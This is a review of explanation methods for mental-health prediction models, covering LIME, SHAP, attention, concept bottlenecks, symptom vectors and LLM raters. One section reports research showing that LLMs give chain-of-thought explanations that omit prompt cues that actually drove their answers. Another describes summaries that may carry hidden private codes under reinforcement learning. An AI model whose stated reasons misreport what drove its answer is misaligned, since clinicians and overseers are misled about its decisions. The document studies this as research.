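The case for black-box models is strongest for speech and text, but a clinician can't see how such a model reached its prediction. The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation from LIME or SHAP, which lists a few features with a number beside each, such as "insomnia +12". The list is easy to read, but it may not accurately reflect what the model computed.

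### LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's data, for example by deleting random words from a message, and runs each copy through the black-box model. It then fits a small linear model to the results, and copies close to the original count for more. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

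L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black-box model, L measures how far g's predictions are from f's, π gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω penalises complexity. In practice the developer often just sets a limit, such as ten words.

Suppose a depression model gives a risk of 80% if a patient's message contains "hopeless" without "not", and 20% otherwise. A message containing "not hopeless" therefore gets 20%. One way to explain this result is to delete either word or both, then fit a linear model to the risks for all four versions, including the original. If the versions count equally, the best-fitting linear model starts at 35%, adds 30 points for "hopeless" and subtracts 30 for "not". In this explanation, "hopeless" counts as evidence of depression, yet deleting that word from the message would leave the risk at 20%. The linear model also gives the original message a risk of 35% instead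 of 20%.

If LIME leaves out the version with both words deleted because it is too far from the original, the scores change to 0 for "hopeless" and −60 for "not", which is a much better account of this message. So the explanation depends on which versions the developer counts as close.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can't be faithful if the black-box model's predictions are highly nonlinear for cases similar to the patient's, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting procedure itself adds uncertainty. LIME picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different lists.

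### SHAP divides a prediction among the features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Take an invented model that predicts the risk of a crisis from two features:

| Patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Insomnia only | 14% |
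| Past suicide attempt only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

For a patient with both insomnia and a past suicide attempt, the prediction is 40%, which is 30 points above the baseline of 10%. SHAP has to divide those 30 points between the two factors. If insomnia comes first, it adds 4 points and the past attempt then adds 26. If the attempt comes first, it adds 10 and insomnia then adds 20. SHAP averages the two orders, so insomnia contributes 12 points and the past attempt 18.

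With M features, the contribution of feature i is

Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

SHAP contributions always add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction, but LIME's may not. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning contributions meets this condition and two others: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature more effect. Their proof shows how to divide the 30 points consistently, but not that dividing them is a good way to explain the prediction.

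In this example, the SHAP values don't show that insomnia and a past attempt interact in the model. If their separate effects simply added up, a patient with both would have a predicted risk of 24%. The model predicts 40%, and SHAP splits the extra 16 points equally between the two factors. A second model with no interaction, in which insomnia alone gave a risk of 22% and a past attempt alone gave 28%, would produce the same SHAP values for this patient, 12 for insomnia and 18 for the past attempt. A clinician who sees "insomnia +12" might expect the prediction to drop to 28% if the patient slept well. That would be correct for the second model, but the first model's prediction would drop to 20%. Developers can calculate interactions separately, but the usual chart leaves them out.

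Sixty features, about as many as in the original REACH VET model, form more than a billion billion sets, so the software has to sample them. It must also fill in a value for every feature it treats as unknown. The usual shortcut takes these values from other patients as if the features were independent, so the explanation can depend partly on the model's predictions for impossible patients, such as one with five psychiatric admissions and no previous contact with services.

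SHAP is most reliable for models that people can already understand without it. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If a recent crisis has a weight of 1.1 and 20% of patients have had one, it contributes 1.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.88 to the log-odds for a patient who has had one. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that SHAP provably does the right thing for an additive model without interactions, but argues that this is nowhere near a solution to the general problem.

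### The case against post hoc explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful to a black-box model, because one that was would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That conclusion is too strong, since clinicians rely on imperfect tests every day. But they usually know how often a test is wrong, and few explanations come with an error rate.

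Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can match a model's predictions almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The linear model would then describe a real pattern in the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

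Explanation methods also disagree with one another. The invented crisis model gives three different answers for the patient with both risk factors:

| Calculation | Insomnia | Past attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to a patient with neither | 4 points | 10 points |
| SHAP | 12 points | 18 points |
| Remove the feature from the patient with both | 20 points | 26 points |

Explanations of the same model can differ without any of them being mistaken, because each measures something different. A clinician who sees only one column of numbers can't tell what it measures. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their everyday work.

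Even when an explanation correctly reports how much a feature contributed to a prediction, it doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome. If clinicians phone the patients they are most worried about, a model can learn that a recent phone call predicts a crisis. SHAP would correctly show that the call raised the prediction, but cancelling the call wouldn't make the patient safer. Likewise, neither the 12 points nor the 20 points for insomnia estimates the effect of treating insomnia.

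Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the institution that built the model, and they advise against requiring explainability. They share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, but Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model, while they would accept a black box that had passed demanding tests. Replacing it would lose little performance in predicting suicide from health records, where a regression came within about 0.01 of the best AUC, but may lose more with clinical text.

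### What developers can learn from an imperfect explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Its accuracy was 94% on held-out posts but only 57% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out posts (89%) but better on the web pages (69%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong model. Burdisso and colleagues found a similar fault in depression models that had learned from the interviewer's questions.

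In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

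Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer the critics by pointing to this kind of benefit. They accept that explanations can be unreliable and say that developers should use an interpretable model whenever possible. But they argue that an explanation can expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial, and that a hospital can demand both validation and explanation. They also think Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about explaining predictions for individual patients apply mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. In a health record, a clinician may notice that the model treated a worrying test result as harmless.

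That last reply works for a feature such as a blood test, but less well for the 768 unlabelled numbers that a text model computes from a patient's message. Ghassemi also accepts that developers can use explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that in a 2020 talk she recommended using them to audit and monitor models, but warned that they could make clinicians overconfident.

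Developers can make better use of explanations than clinicians because they can test what an explanation suggests. If it points to a message header, they can remove the header, retrain the model and measure what happens. A clinician with one explanation for one patient can't do that. A suspicious explanation is also stronger evidence of a bad model than a sensible-looking one is of a good model, because a bad model can produce sensible explanations for most patients.

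### A test on hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods on hospital records. They trained three deep models on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). For about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, they removed the features each method ranked as important and measured how far the prediction fell. They also removed the features each method ranked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

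Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of death. Removing the features that an explanation method labels important lowers the prediction to 20%, a fall of 0.40. Removing the features it labels unimportant instead lowers the prediction to 55%, a fall of 0.05. The explanation method then scores 0.40 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.38. Fan and colleagues compared these scores with those of a baseline that picked features at random.

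| Method | Better than random features |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 comparisons |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Integrated gradients tracks how the prediction changes as every feature moves gradually from a neutral value to the patient's value. DeepLIFT passes differences back through the network layer by layer, and GIM corrects for cases where attention can hide a feature's influence.

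Gradient-weighted attention did best overall in the tests by Fan and colleagues, beating integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and running about 15 times faster. It combines attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. Its success is therefore not evidence for charts of attention weights alone. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a review for psychiatric researchers, suggests using attention weights to understand a model's decisions, but a raw weight shows only where the model took information from. A model could put a high weight on "hopeless" because the word raises the predicted risk or because a nearby "not" cancels it.

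An explanation based on attention also requires a model that has an attention layer. When Fan and colleagues added one to a network that lacked it, the network's AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for predicting death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for predicting ketoacidosis. This loss is about as large as the ensemble's advantage over a regression in suicide prediction, though Fan and colleagues consider the performance unharmed.

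LIME's poor result may partly reflect its settings. Fan and colleagues gave it 200 altered copies per prediction, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had used 15,000 in their own tests. More copies would have taken longer, and explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would already have taken an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. SHAP is therefore too slow for routinely auditing a large population, but it takes only about eight seconds per patient, which is easily fast enough for a clinic.

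None of the tasks was psychiatric. The test also shares a weakness with SHAP. Removing features creates unusual patient records, so a prediction may fall because the records differ from the data the model was trained on.

### Reshaping SHAP for psychosis assessment

A faithful list of features can still be useless to a clinician. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that screens interview transcripts for a high risk of psychosis. The data were 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30, about 84% of whom research assistants had classed as high risk.

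CHiRPE sorts the interview into 15 symptom areas, such as ideas of guilt, by matching the interviewer's standard questions. An LLM summarises each part in the third person. A smaller transformer then classifies each summary, and the most common classification becomes the overall result. That result was right about 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the same kind of transformer on unsorted transcripts. Labelling everyone high risk would also have been right about 84% of the time. The gain came mainly from recognising healthy people. In one version, specificity rose from 40% to 81%, while sensitivity fell from 96% to 93%.

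Standard SHAP charts show the contribution of single words. With advice from clinicians, Fong and colleagues added up the contributions within each symptom area, picked out the sentence that contributed most to a high-risk result, and had another LLM write a short narrative around it with a quotation from the interview. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants rated how interpretable each format was, from 1 to 5:

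| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| Narrative | 4.08 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with narrative | 4.32 |

The ratings show that clinicians prefer explanations organised by symptom. They don't measure faithfulness, which CHiRPE could lose at several steps. SHAP describes how the classifier used the summary, not the interview. If the first LLM left out a patient's denial, the SHAP values could not reveal the omission. The narrative adds neighbouring sentences and a quotation, and these may have had no effect on the classification. The sentence format also shows only the evidence that pushed towards high risk, so a clinician wouldn't see the evidence against it. Fong and colleagues could check the narratives by deleting the facts each one mentions and running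 the classifier again.

### When an LLM explains its own answer

An LLM can write an explanation without SHAP. Many LLMs also write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025), a proposal for mental health screening, describes this as making the model's logical path "transparent by design". Readers can see the written steps, but the answer may not depend on them.

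*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews several tests of whether LLMs' explanations can be relied on. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues changed LLMs' answers by adding misleading cues to the prompt, and the explanations never mentioned the cues. For example, an LLM might choose option A because A was correct in every example it had received, then justify the choice by the patient's symptoms. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues also found after-the-fact justifications with ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between models. Afolabi and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from chains of thought and found that only about 10% of the steps affected the answer when deleted individually. Deleting a step improved predictions about as often as it made them worse.

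The 10% figure probably understates how much the steps matter. If two steps mention a past suicide attempt, deleting either one may not change the answer, even though deleting both would. Researchers also disagree about what counts as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper with the opposite view, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. An explanation can leave out one influence and still contain steps that the answer depended on. But leaving out the influence of the patient's ethnicity is a serious omission, even if the rest of the explanation is right.

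A correct answer doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested LLMs on clinical decisions and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. One possible reason is that an LLM can answer a familiar question from patterns in its training data, without relying much on the reasoning it writes out. Repeating the question or asking several LLMs doesn't solve the problem, because the answers can agree even when the reasons behind them differ.

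A clinician can still use a written explanation as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that the patient stopped taking lithium in March, the clinician can check it against the record, whether or not it influenced the model's answer.

### What psychiatrists thought of DepressLLM's explanations

In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained LLMs on transcripts in which 3,699 people in South Korea described a happy memory and a painful one. The system estimates a probability for every possible PHQ-9 score from 0 to 27. It adds up the probabilities on each side of a cut-off and uses the difference between the two totals as its confidence. If 98% of the probability lies at 5 points or above and 2% lies below, the system predicts depression with a confidence of 0.96. The best version had an AUC of 0.789 at the 5-point cut-off.

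Moon and colleagues also had the LLM write an explanation and state its confidence. Requiring an explanation left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.786. The stated confidence was misleading, because results got worse among the predictions that the LLM rated as more certain. Confidence calculated from the LLM's probabilities worked much better than the stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 73% across all 740 test participants to 93% among the 11.5% with a calculated confidence above 0.95.

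Two psychiatrists then reviewed 16 cases in which the system had been very confident but had disagreed with the patient's PHQ-9 result. Both agreed with the system in 12 cases and disagreed with each other in the other four. They found most of the explanations clinically appropriate, but said the system sometimes treated past symptoms as current, overlooked signs of resilience and failed to flag transcripts that contained too little information. In one case, it gave too much weight to distressing words from a parent talking about a son who had died.

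The review is weak evidence that the system was right and the questionnaire wrong. Both psychiatrists co-authored the paper, and they judged the system's predictions without first making independent diagnoses. They also assessed whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful. The complaint about the bereaved parent could reflect a fault in the prediction or only in the explanation. Moon and colleagues could find out which by removing the passage about the son and seeing whether the predicted score changed.

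### Reading symptoms inside an LLM

Another approach examines the numbers an LLM computes while processing a text, rather than what it writes. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, tried this with Google's Gemma-3-27B. They sorted 51 symptom descriptions from sources such as the PHQ-9 and DSM-5 into mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. The 21st of the model's 62 layers represents each word as a list of 5,376 numbers. The researchers averaged these lists across the descriptions in each group to get one "symptom vector" per group. They could then calculate how much of each vector a new passage contained.

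They tested the vectors on 423 passages from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit. The median scores were:

| Subject of the passage | Mood score | Bodily score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the passages on the matching subject score highest, and Zhu and colleagues present this as agreement with clinicians. In all three rows, however, the highest score is for suicidality, so a typical description of poor sleep would appear to be mainly about suicide. The scores can rank passages by how much they concern suicide, but they can't yet show what a single passage is about. One reason is that the three vectors point in almost the same direction, so separating them magnifies small differences in the text.

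Another vector, for depression in general, scored a depressive passage higher than a description of a happy moment 79% of the time. One of the happy moments with the highest depression scores was about a sore throat clearing up. The researchers tested only one model, and a different LLM had rewritten every passage in the third person to remove differences in style. They state that their method is not a clinical instrument.

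The results show that information about symptoms is present inside the LLM, but not that the LLM uses it to reach a diagnosis. Gemma made no diagnosis in this study, so there was no prediction to explain. Researchers could test for a link by shifting the LLM's internal numbers along the suicidality vector and checking whether its rating of a patient's risk changes. Alternatively, developers can build the link in by using a model that has to calculate its prediction from named symptoms.

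## Can a deep model be made interpretable by design?

A concept bottleneck model is a deep model that has to calculate its prediction from concepts people can name. It first estimates the concepts from raw data, such as a patient's message, and a simple rule then computes the result from those estimates alone. In the notation of Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*:

c = φ(x)

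y = ψ(c)

Here x is the message, φ is the deep model, c is its list of concept scores and ψ is the rule. The concepts could be the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and the rule could add up their scores. Because the rule's only input is these scores, the message can affect the result only through them. A SHAP chart, by contrast, does not affect the prediction.

When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, developers needed training examples labelled with both the concepts and the outcome. Symptom labels are scarce in mental health data, but an LLM can now mark symptoms in a text without labelled examples.

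### From a message to a severity score

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic: "Most days I feel low and can't enjoy anything. I'm awake until four nearly every night, and I'm tired more often than not. When my marriage ended last year, I felt like a complete failure."

The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks. Each symptom scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" and 3 for "nearly every day". An LLM might fill it in like this:

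| Symptom | Words in the message | LLM's score | After the clinician's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | "Most days I feel low" | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of interest | "can't enjoy anything" | 2 | 2 |
| Poor sleep | "awake until four nearly every night" | 3 | 3 |
| Tiredness | "tired more often than not" | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling like a failure | "felt like a complete failure" | 2 | 0 |
| Appetite, concentration, movement, thoughts of self-harm | Not mentioned | 0 | 0 |
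| **Total** | | **11** | **9** |

A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen, so the rule flags this patient. The clinician notices that the feeling of failure dates from last year and changes that score to 0. The total falls to 9 and the flag disappears. The clinician can do this on paper, without running the LLM again. Moon and colleagues' depression model sometimes made the same mistake.

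The zeros for unmentioned symptoms need checking too. If the clinician asks about concentration and the patient has struggled with it on several days, the total rises to 10 and the flag returns. A good extraction system therefore records "not mentioned" separately from "absent".

### Counting symptoms or letting the LLM decide

An LLM could instead reason about the message and choose the severity itself. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, compared the two approaches on two sets of 706 Reddit posts that other researchers had labelled for depression severity. In the free-reasoning version, the LLM discussed the symptoms and then picked a label. In the extraction version, it marked each PHQ-9 symptom as present, absent or unclear, and quoted the post word for word for every symptom it marked present. A rule then converted the number of symptoms into a label.

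Chen set the rule's cut-offs in two ways. The preset cut-offs came from the DSM-5, which requires at least five symptoms for a major depressive episode, so five or more counted as severe. The fitted cut-offs were those that worked best on 600 labelled training posts. The table shows agreement with the labels, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Posts and LLM | Free reasoning | Count, preset cut-offs | Count, fitted cut-offs |
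|---|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DepSeverity, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| DepSeverity, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| DepSign, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| DepSign, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DepSign, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Counting symptoms did not significantly improve the results of the two larger LLMs, DeepSeek and Claude. It helped the small Qwen model on DepSign mainly by keeping it from labeling too many posts severe. When Qwen reasoned freely, it labeled 526 of the 706 posts severe, although only 50 were.

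Counting was much more consistent than free reasoning. When Chen ran the two larger LLMs twice on the same 706 DepSeverity posts, 105 and 132 labels changed between runs with free reasoning, but only 21 and 29 changed with counting. A clinician can also check the quotations, and at least 97.7% of the larger LLMs' quotations appeared word for word in the post.

Counting missed most of the severe cases, which is a serious drawback. With each of the two larger LLMs, the preset rule missed 42 of the 50 severe posts in DepSign, while free reasoning missed 16 and 19. To find out why, Chen had each LLM write a line on every symptom and then choose the label itself. It missed 13 to 19 severe posts. When a rule counted the symptoms in those same lines, it missed 37 to 44. The LLMs therefore had enough information to recognise many of these posts as severe, but the count discarded it.

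A symptom count gives every symptom equal weight. Someone who writes only about a plan to end their life has one symptom, so they would be rated moderate under the DepSign rule. A service could fix that failure with another readable rule, such as sending any mention of current suicidal thoughts straight to a clinician. Weights can also help. On DepSeverity, Chen fitted a model to the same nine symptoms and gave the rarer labels more influence. The model missed 14 to 26 of the 56 severe posts, compared with 43 to 49 for the count with fitted cut-offs, though its overall agreement was lower.

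DepSeverity, however, is a weak test of depression models. Its posts came from a dataset about stress, and none of the source forums was about depression. Chen, who is not a clinician, reread 25 of its "severe" posts using clinical criteria and found no depressive content in 13. DepSign, which includes depression forums, is a more informative test.

### How much the symptom scores depend on the LLM

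Adding up symptom scores is easy to check, but nobody can follow how an LLM produces those scores. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) measured how much the choice of LLM matters, using the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews and comparing the results with participants' own PHQ-8 answers. Lin created 880 "raters" by combining 11 LLMs with different instructions, answer formats, scoring methods and transcript versions, and each rater assessed every participant.

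Lin then analysed 330 raters that all summed eight symptom scores in the same way. The choice of LLM explained 30.0% of the variation in their totals, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Because the summing was identical, the disagreement came from how the raters scored symptoms from the text.

The AUC does not reveal this problem. Typical versions of two LLMs, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire, they would give very different results:

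| LLM | People flagged | Positive screens caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 29 | 51 |

The two models rank people about equally well, but Mistral gives higher scores throughout, so many more people reach the threshold of 10. Details with no clinical meaning also changed how many people were flagged. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points.

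Some of this is easy to fix. Lin used 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores to reset each rater's threshold. Accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. The rest of the disagreement is harder to remove because the raters rank people differently. Even when they had to select equal numbers of people, two raters made different decisions about 18% of participants.

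Lin also found that a rater's eight symptom scores usually rose and fell together, whether or not they were accurate. One explanation is that an LLM scores every symptom from a single overall impression of the person. In the worked case, the clinician's change of the failure score to 0 would then correct only one mistake. If the LLM raised every score because the message sounded bleak, the other eight would still be too high. Requiring a quotation for each symptom, as Chen did, makes this problem easier to spot.

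All 11 LLMs were small by 2026 standards, with at most 21 billion parameters, and they answered without writing out their reasoning. The larger ones ranked participants better but were no better calibrated. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. The psychiatrists in Moon and colleagues' study suspected that some people scored low because they were poorly aware of their own mood.

### What leaks through and what gets lost

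A bottleneck can also carry information beyond what its labels describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose developers train the symptom scores and the final rule together and allow decimal scores. The model might learn to give tiredness a score of 2.0 for most tired patients but 2.3 for those whose interviewer asked about therapy. The extra 0.3 improves the prediction because, as in DAIC-WOZ, that question is a clue to depression. A clinician would see only a slightly higher score for tiredness.

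Whole-number scores leave less room for leakage, but nine symptoms scored from 0 to 3 can form 262,144 combinations, so a model could still encode other information by raising a score by a point. It is safer to build the symptom step without using the final outcome. The LLMs in Chen's extraction test never saw the severity labels, so they weren't rewarded for encoding clues about severity in the symptom scores. Developers can also test for leakage by replacing the model's symptom scores with careful ratings by clinicians. If the outcome becomes harder to predict, the model's scores may have contained information beyond the symptoms.

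A model built on a fixed list of symptoms ignores anything that isn't on the list. The PHQ-9 has no question about hearing voices, drinking or a recent bereavement, so a patient could describe all three in detail without adding a point to their score. *What Symptoms and How Long?* describes a depression model that learns symptoms and their duration from social media posts, and reports finding symptoms that questionnaires leave out.

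Adding an unnamed concept recovers some of the lost information but makes leakage possible again. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes a classifier restricted to the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and a version with one extra artificial neuron that can learn any other sign of depression. According to the paper, this neuron may also learn shortcuts that fail on new data.

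Another option is to learn the concepts from data and let an expert choose among them. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) point out that the most predictive concepts may make little sense to a clinician, so their method proposes several sets of concepts. On health records, it found four of five concepts that the researchers had defined in advance but withheld from the model.

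### A written summary of phone and sensor data

*TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a written summary. It is designed for data from phones and wearable devices, such as sleep, movement and phone use. An LLM reads 14 days of measurements and describes the patterns in ordinary language. The same LLM then predicts an anxiety or depression score from 0 to 6 from the summary alone.

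Nobody has written model summaries for the LLM to copy, so Fan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. For each two-week record, the LLM writes eight summaries and makes a prediction from each. If p is the prediction and y the person's actual score, the reward is

exp(−(p − y)² / (2 × 1.2²))

A perfect prediction earns 1, an error of one point earns 0.71 and an error of three points earns 0.04. Training makes the LLM more likely to write summaries like those that led to better predictions.

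The researchers tested it on students from groups and time periods that were not in its training data. The table gives the average error, in points, on GLOBEM, the more demanding of their two datasets.

| Method | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| LLM predicts directly, untrained | 2.19 | 2.87 |
| LLM writes a summary first, untrained | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| LLM predicts directly, trained | 1.34 | 1.34 |
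| LLM writes a summary first, trained (TimeSRL) | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Linear regression | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Best earlier method without an LLM | 1.28 | 1.26 |

Writing a summary first made the untrained LLM's predictions much worse. One student had an anxiety score of 1 and slept very little on just one night in the two weeks. The untrained LLM emphasised poor sleep and isolation in its summary and predicted a 6. The trained LLM described the bad night as an exception, noted that the student's sleep had recovered, and predicted a 1.

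With training, the summary bottleneck improved accuracy in this case. But TimeSRL beat a linear regression, which people can already read, by only 0.11 to 0.12 points on a seven-level scale. On the other dataset, it tied with the best earlier method for predicting depression. When Fan and colleagues trained it on that dataset and tested it on GLOBEM, its error for depression rose to 1.43.

A clinician could add to the summary that the patient was travelling on the night of poor sleep, then ask for a new prediction. Fan and colleagues suggest this kind of editing but have not tested it. It would also be less transparent than correcting a PHQ-9 score, because an LLM interprets the summary and nobody can work out beforehand how an edit will change the prediction.

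The summary can also leak information. The same LLM writes and reads it, and training rewards any wording that improves the prediction. A phrase such as "mixed stability" could come to stand for a low score, regardless of what it means to a clinician. Training also penalises drifting too far from the LLM's original language, which makes such private codes less likely. Fan and colleagues warn that a readable summary isn't necessarily faithful, and they examined only a few summaries.

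### Explaining a prediction by similar people

Prototype models compare a new patient with typical examples, as clinicians sometimes do. Mahdavinejad, Monadjemi and colleagues built one called ProtoDep to detect depression from Twitter posts (*They Look Like Each Other*, 2024).

ProtoDep prompts GPT-4 for examples of how people might describe each PHQ-9 symptom. It converts these examples into lists of numbers and uses them to create seven prototypes per symptom, which training then moves closer to real tweets. A tweet such as "awake at 4 again" should end up close to the sleep prototypes. A deep network also condenses each person's tweets into a single profile and compares it with learned prototypes of depressed and non-depressed users. Finally, ProtoDep computes a weighted sum of the symptom and user similarities. The explanation lists the person's likely symptoms and the most similar people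 in the dataset.

ProtoDep averaged an F1 score of 0.944 across five samples, compared with 0.972 for the best existing model. A variant trained differently scored 0.990. All these models would probably score lower in clinical use. The depressed group had posted phrases such as "I've been diagnosed with depression", while nobody in the control group had ever used a word containing "depress". A model might separate the two groups largely by detecting such words.

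The comparison with similar people also has limited value as an explanation. A deep network computes the profiles, so the model can match two people without showing what they have in common. They might share symptoms of depression or just both be students who tweet about exams at night. The profiles also go into the final sum alongside the symptoms, so information can bypass the symptom scores. During training, ProtoDep assigns every tweet to its nearest symptom, including tweets on unrelated topics such as football.

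### Rules drafted by an LLM

Unlike the systems described so far, which run a deep model on every new patient, *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one only during development. An LLM writes a short computer program that classifies patients with explicit rules. The program can be a decision tree or a scoring system.

The LLM drafts the program using statistics from the training data and its own medical knowledge of each feature, including plausible cut-offs. The software runs the draft on past patients and shows the LLM where the program went wrong. The LLM then makes a small change, such as moving a cut-off, and explains why. After several rounds, the software keeps the version that did best on a separate set of patients. An auditor can read the final rules, the reason given for each one and every earlier version. The automatic checks confirm that the code is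 valid, but not that the medical reasons are correct.

Xu and colleagues describe the method's performance as comparable to that of leading models. Their results for depression don't support this. The task was to identify depression from substances in the blood, with 3,000 people in the training data and equal numbers with and without depression in the test:

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
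|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-drafted rules | 56% | 72% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 59% | 60% | 58% |
| Logistic regression | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| Generalised additive model | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| LightGBM, a tree ensemble | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The LLM-drafted rules did worse than all three conventional interpretable models in the table, so there is little reason to use the rules for this task.

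The method looks better by F1, which Xu and colleagues emphasise, especially for small samples. With ten people in the training data, the rules scored 0.623 and logistic regression 0.520. But when half the sample are cases, a model can get a high F1 by flagging many people. Flagging everyone would have scored 0.667. Logistic regression was also slightly more accurate, at 55.5% against 53.3%. The LLM's medical knowledge might help more with symptoms and life events than with blood chemistry.

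The choice of LLM mattered, as it did in Lin's study. Rules written by GPT-5.5 identified 90% of people with depression but wrongly flagged 81% of those without it. Here, though, the finished rules give the same answer every time, so a service can discover such a bias before using them on patients.

### Steerling-8B and the objection to it

Guide Labs has applied the bottleneck idea to a whole language model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Because the model can write about any subject, it needs far more than nine symptoms as its concepts. The developers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a separate model that used them to label over a trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

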